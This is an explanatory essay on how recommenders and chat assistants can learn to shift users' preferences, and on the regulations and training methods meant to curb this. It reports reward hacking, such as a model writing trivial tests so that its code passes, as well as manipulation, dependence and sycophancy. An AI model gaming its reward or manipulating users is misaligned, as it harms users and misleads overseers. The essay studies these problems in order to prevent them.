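
Human approval before release helps only if reviewers weigh something besides a version's score. OpenAI failed to do this with the GPT-4o update. Reviewers also see a version for days at most, so they can't notice changes in users that take months.

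The last break at this link separates memory from training. ChatGPT has a separate setting for each, so a user can let the assistant remember them without letting OpenAI train on their chats. The assistant can then adapt to that user, but what it learns about their weaknesses doesn't spread to other users through the weights. This break doesn't stop a loop that runs entirely through memory, such as one in which the assistant keeps notes on which answers brought the user back.

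### Action

An assistant that only answers messages has fewer chances to influence people than one that contacts them first. A developer could, for example, allow a daily summary but no messages meant to draw someone back. If influence fades between contacts, making them rarer also reduces the long-run gain from changing people. Such a limit doesn't affect conversations that users start, and it rules out some real help, such as OpenAI's example of a refund on a television, which depends on a dot finding the lower price before the user asks.

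On a feed, the equivalent break is to let users choose or reorder what they see. With a chronological option, the ranking model no longer orders the posts, but users still see accounts they found through earlier rankings, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. The option can also expose users to more untrustworthy content, as Guess and colleagues found on Facebook, and users spend less time on the platform. Controls for reordering a feed let the platform observe more, because each choice reveals something about the user.

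### European rules

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The first platforms had to comply in August 2023. For users who pick this version, the loop is cut at the observation step, because the recommender does not use profiles of them. But Article 38 does not make this version the default, and a platform can still rank posts by general popularity and use A/B tests to choose between rankings.

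The EU's AI Act prohibits an outcome without requiring designers to cut any particular link in the loop. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, the ban could reach a model that learned to deceive users without anyone planning it, though the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about such cases. A company may still train on engagement, and a slow change in taste that does each person a little harm would probably fall outside the ban.

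### Feeds for minors in the United States

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, makes it unlawful to provide "addictive feeds" to minors without verifiable parental consent, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The definition, as described in PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*, covers feeds that recommend, select or prioritize users' posts based on information associated with the user or the device. One exception is feeds that use only information not persistently associated with the user. The law therefore mainly targets long-term observation. A feed that responded to the current session and then discarded the data might be legal, and it could still learn from teenagers as a group.

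According to EPIC's *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go Into Effect*, the law applies only to users a company knows are minors until January 2027. After that, companies will have to assess users' ages. The state must adopt rules for these assessments by 1 January, and in late November 2026 it was still reviewing public comments on its draft.

Technology companies have challenged the law since it passed. An appeals court let most of it take effect in September 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*). In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block it and called personalized feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' own interests, not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, disagrees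 and argues that the law keeps teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other people (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*).

The case is back before the appeals court. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's October argument that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children. A habit-forming feed changes what its users want, which fits poorly with the idea of a feed as a mirror. In a closed loop both descriptions can be true, because some of the interests a feed reflects may come from what it showed users earlier.

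In September 2026, California also barred social media companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act limits how platforms act on minors as well as what they observe about them. From 25 January 2027, covered platforms will need verifiable parental consent to give minors an addictive feed or send them notifications at night (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, 2026). A platform is covered if such feeds account for at least 20% of its user interactions (Crowell & Moring, *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*, 2026).

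### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules affect more of the loop than the European and American ones. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, includes these requirements:

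- **Measurement:** Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence (Article 10).
- **Update:** Providers need a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise (Article 16).
- **Observation:** Users must be able to delete their chat history (Article 16).
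- **Action:** Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation (Articles 18 and 19).

Article 10 is the only provision in these laws aimed directly at what a system optimizes for, but it concerns the provider's goals. A company that rewards its system for return visits could say its goal is usefulness, even if the reward also favours dependence.

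Article 8 instead regulates results. In City-Yuwa's translation, it prohibits catering to users so excessively that this induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Under that wording, a regulator might have to prove both the dependence and the damage. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists excessive catering, dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, which would make a violation much easier to prove.

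Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford that, but the authorities can also order it to shut the service down.

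## Can a model learn from users without being rewarded for changing them?

A developer can keep all four links and change how the system calculates its score. The system still learns from users' reactions, but reactions it produced by changing what users want don't raise its score.

Carey and colleagues sketched a redesign of this kind for a social media feed. A separate model predicts what users would click if they still had their original opinions, and the feed is rewarded for those predicted clicks instead of the real ones. If a post makes users angrier and they click more as a result, the predicted clicks don't increase, so the feed gets no extra reward for making them angry.

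The prediction model is difficult to get right because ordinary logs include clicks from people whom earlier posts had already changed. If the model is trained on those clicks, its predictions will bring back the incentive to change users. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on users who each saw a single post, though the second would have very little information about any individual.

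### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalized this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a system's environment "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its feed should reward. With a path-specific objective, the company only has to mark beliefs as delicate, and training then stops rewarding influence over them.

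To score an action a, the designers choose a default action ā, such as showing a random post. They estimate the course that the delicate state Z would have taken after the default, written Z_ā. The score is then

U_{π, Z_ā, a},

the total reward if the system takes action a and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate state behaves as it would have under ā. A feed that recommends a cooking video gets credit if the user would have enjoyed the video anyway. It gets no credit for making the user keener on cooking. In the invented example of the chat assistant, if the user is scored as still in state A, pushing earns 0.6 a day against 1 for serving at every horizon.

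A system trained this way still responds to changes that have already happened. In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, earning 10 instead of the 1 it would get for the long path. With the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person stays put. But if a random action pushes the person in, the agent takes the short path. An assistant built like this would also cater to a user's new tastes, including any it had created by accident.

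Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the natural course of the delicate state:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how the user would develop under a policy that the designers trust. This is the most principled option, but it needs a good simulator.
- **State baseline:** write a rule for how such preferences usually change by themselves.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the preferences stay as they are. This is close to Carey and colleagues' redesign, and it suits preferences that change little over the period.

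Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

### The test in a simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had made readers' interests change faster. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly win loyal readers by being good. The selection step then scored each recommender as if readers' interests had followed their natural course.

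All three versions reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training. Accuracy was about the same as without the method, loyalty changed as quickly as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, rotating recommenders among copies of the environment, slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

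Interests still drifted under every version, and even when recommendations were random, because these simulated readers come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each reader the same topics more often, so it changes readers' interests faster even though it isn't rewarded for doing so.

The method's main assumption is that side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. A single counterexample can prove that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable.

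They also describe how the assumption could fail. The content that most interests a user might also radicalize them, and the recommender's score wouldn't fall as the user became more extreme. Cutting the path from the user's state to the score removes the reward for manipulation, but it also removes any penalty for harm that would have lowered the score through that path.

In practice, experiments on users also can't measure this kind of score when an interaction lasts more than one step. The score combines the results of one action with the preferences that would have followed another, and no real person is ever in both situations. Designers can calculate it in a simulation, but they need a model of how people's preferences change.

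### Estimating preference shifts from logged data

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning such a model from records of what a platform showed each user and what the user chose. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as another list, x. The item's value to the user is x·u_t, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

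A neural network takes the user's history as input and estimates u_t for the next step. A fixed rule turns that estimate into a predicted choice from the next set of items, with more valuable items more likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices resemble the real ones. The network has no direct data on users' preferences, so it infers the ones that best explain their behaviour.

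The researchers let a new recommender choose items for a simulated user, draw the user's choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat. They run this simulation many times before any real person uses the recommender, to forecast how it would change people's preferences.

The forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare it with two "safe" courses. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences, u_0. The other is the natural course, which they approximate by the preferences u_t^rnd that the user would develop if a recommender showed random items. The penalized objective adds up, over all steps, the average of

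x_t·u_t + ν₁ (x_t·u_0) + ν₂ (x_t·u_t^rnd),

where x_t is the item that the user chooses under the new recommender, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The first term is engagement, or how much the user values the item now. The others measure how much the user would have valued the same item with their initial preferences and with their natural ones. A recommender that teaches someone to love what they used to hate gains on the first term and loses on the second. Because the first term remains, this objective weakens the incentive to change users without removing it.

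Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices less random, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers chose this set-up so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. Without the penalty, that learner drove users' preferences into one narrow region. A myopic learner did the same to a lesser degree.

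The table shows the results with "oracle" training, in which the recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. Each figure is a session total averaged across 1,000 sessions, and the three terms have equal weight.

| Items valued by | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
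| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would initially have given a slightly negative value. The penalty raised its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The penalized recommender was trained to maximize this same sum, so the increase mainly confirms that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether the two reference courses are good.

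A real platform has no perfect model of its users, so the researchers also trained long-horizon recommenders entirely on the learned user model. The penalized recommender scored 15.52 on the true simulated users, and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The learned model estimated these scores at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but overestimated the score of the unpenalized, manipulative recommender by a factor of about two.

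The network still predicted well when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate rule for how people choose. Real people would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and the method might need far more data. A random feed is also an odd stand-in for a natural life. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see and weigh all the available content, but no such people exist.

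Researchers have since built more elaborate user simulators, including one described in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026). Its predictions change when someone edits a user's past ratings from five stars to one. The paper attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to chance or unrecorded circumstances. But the simulator is meant to train recommenders for engagement, the use that Carroll and colleagues wanted to restrain.

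### Stricter objectives

In 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues examined three objectives that restrict influence more directly. As before, θ is a user's state, R_θ is how a user in that state scores events, and π_noop is the policy of inaction.

- **Natural-shifts reward** scores each step by the preferences that the user would have had under inaction. It maximizes Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).
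- **Constrained real-time reward** uses the user's actual judgement at each step, but allows only policies under which preferences evolve exactly as they would under inaction.
- **ParetoUD** allows a policy only if every version of the user that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. That is, E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_{π_noop}[Σ R_θ] for every reachable θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

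These are the best policies under each objective in the earlier examples, with news counting as inaction in the clickbait case:

| Objective | Bob and conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry | Clickbait, one or two steps | Diana's exercise nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Do nothing | Encourage poetry | Show clickbait | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show news | Do nothing |
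| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show news | Do nothing |

Natural-shifts reward has the same flaw as path-specific scoring. Someone who sees only news never becomes disillusioned with clickbait, so the objective keeps using the judgement of a person who still enjoys it and never counts the later disappointment. The same problem arises with Derek, because without the assistant he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

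The constrained objective avoids both mistakes by forbidding any departure from the natural course. But almost anything useful an assistant tells someone will change what they believe or want at least slightly, so in practice the constraint could rule out nearly every action.

ParetoUD is more flexible, and it fixes a problem with adding up scores from different versions of a person. In the earlier example, the user rejects influence both before and after it, yet influence gets the higher total score. Under ParetoUD, each version of the user compares the two plans by its own scores. The version before influence gives 5 to influence followed by doing nothing, and 10 to doing nothing twice. The version after influence gives them 45 and 50, so both versions reject the influence.

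However, every version of Diana can also veto a policy. Tired Diana can block nudges that energized Diana would welcome. Inaction always passes, because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction, and it may be the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the criterion is conservative, but add that designers might reconsider building a system that has no clearly good options.

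A policy can influence a user in questionable ways even if every version of him approves of it. In one example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because every version of him prefers the extra water. But the anxiety lowers the score he gives his days from −1 to −5. The anxious version of him would be anxious with or without the policy, so he doesn't count the fear against it when he compares it with inaction.

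### When people want to change

Some systems are meant to change people, and Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A tutor has failed if its students end up believing and enjoying exactly what they would have without lessons.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes a similar objection to path-specific objectives and to the penalty for unnatural shifts. Causal analysis alone can't show whether a user welcomes a change the recommender causes. The paper proposes that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a system that kept his tastes on their natural course would deny him something he wants. Someone with a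 guilty pleasure would rather enjoy it less.

People also care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which a person chooses, with manipulation, which someone else does without permission. They suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change the user, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. But to ask for consent this way, the system would need to predict how each item affects a person, which again requires a good model of the user.

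Alice first told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, which expressed a meta-preference. The assistant could at least remind her of that instruction before ordering the fast food. But she may have reconsidered for good reasons, so the instruction doesn't settle what the assistant should do next.

A recommender could also change people's meta-preferences first, so that they approve of the changes it makes next. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this risk and don't know how easy it would be. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change even that wish. If approval counts towards the score, the system may have a control incentive over approval. Recording people's wishes before the system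 has influenced them would reduce this problem, but relying on old wishes for too long would bring back lock-in.

Kanwal and Tran would allow a limited amount of influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline π_0 suited to the setting, and require

Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t]) ≤ B,

where d measures the distance between the two and B is an influence budget. A second limit caps the distance at any one step. In education, the baseline could be a human tutor, so a system could change students as much as a tutor would without using up the budget. They would also require that the person endorse the outcome at the end. Converted Bob would endorse his own conversion, so that requirement needs the budget beside it. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure the distance and how large B should be.

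### Tests on language models

The closest tests on language models change other parts of the score. They don't compare users with how they would have turned out without the assistant.

Ordinary preference models, which learn from human judgements to score answers, may not reliably screen out answers that could disempower the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a test in which a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among several answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had no strong preference for disempowering answers, but it sometimes chose them when better ones were available. The prompts were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

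*RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the model's advice before they rate it. Across three consultancy tasks, this training left users better off than training on immediate ratings, and experiments with people supported the result. Like a delayed rating, a simulated outcome can expose bad advice, but it offers less protection against a lasting change in what the user wants.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) adjusts the reward score during training. A language model periodically reads the trained model's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside tests.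 With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results. But the penalties apply only to behaviour visible in the text, and a series of kind, reasonable replies could make a user dependent even if no single reply looks like a bad habit.

*MONA* keeps training myopic, but each action's reward is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one test, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write test cases that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

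Applied to a chat assistant, MONA would reward replies that an overseer expects to be good for the user, instead of rewarding the user's later visits. The overseer must judge each reply without seeing what happened afterward, because multi-step reward hacking can reappear if approval depends on outcomes. MONA can't prevent sycophancy that is rewarded within a single reply. The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, since a model trained this way may miss good strategies that its overseers don't understand.
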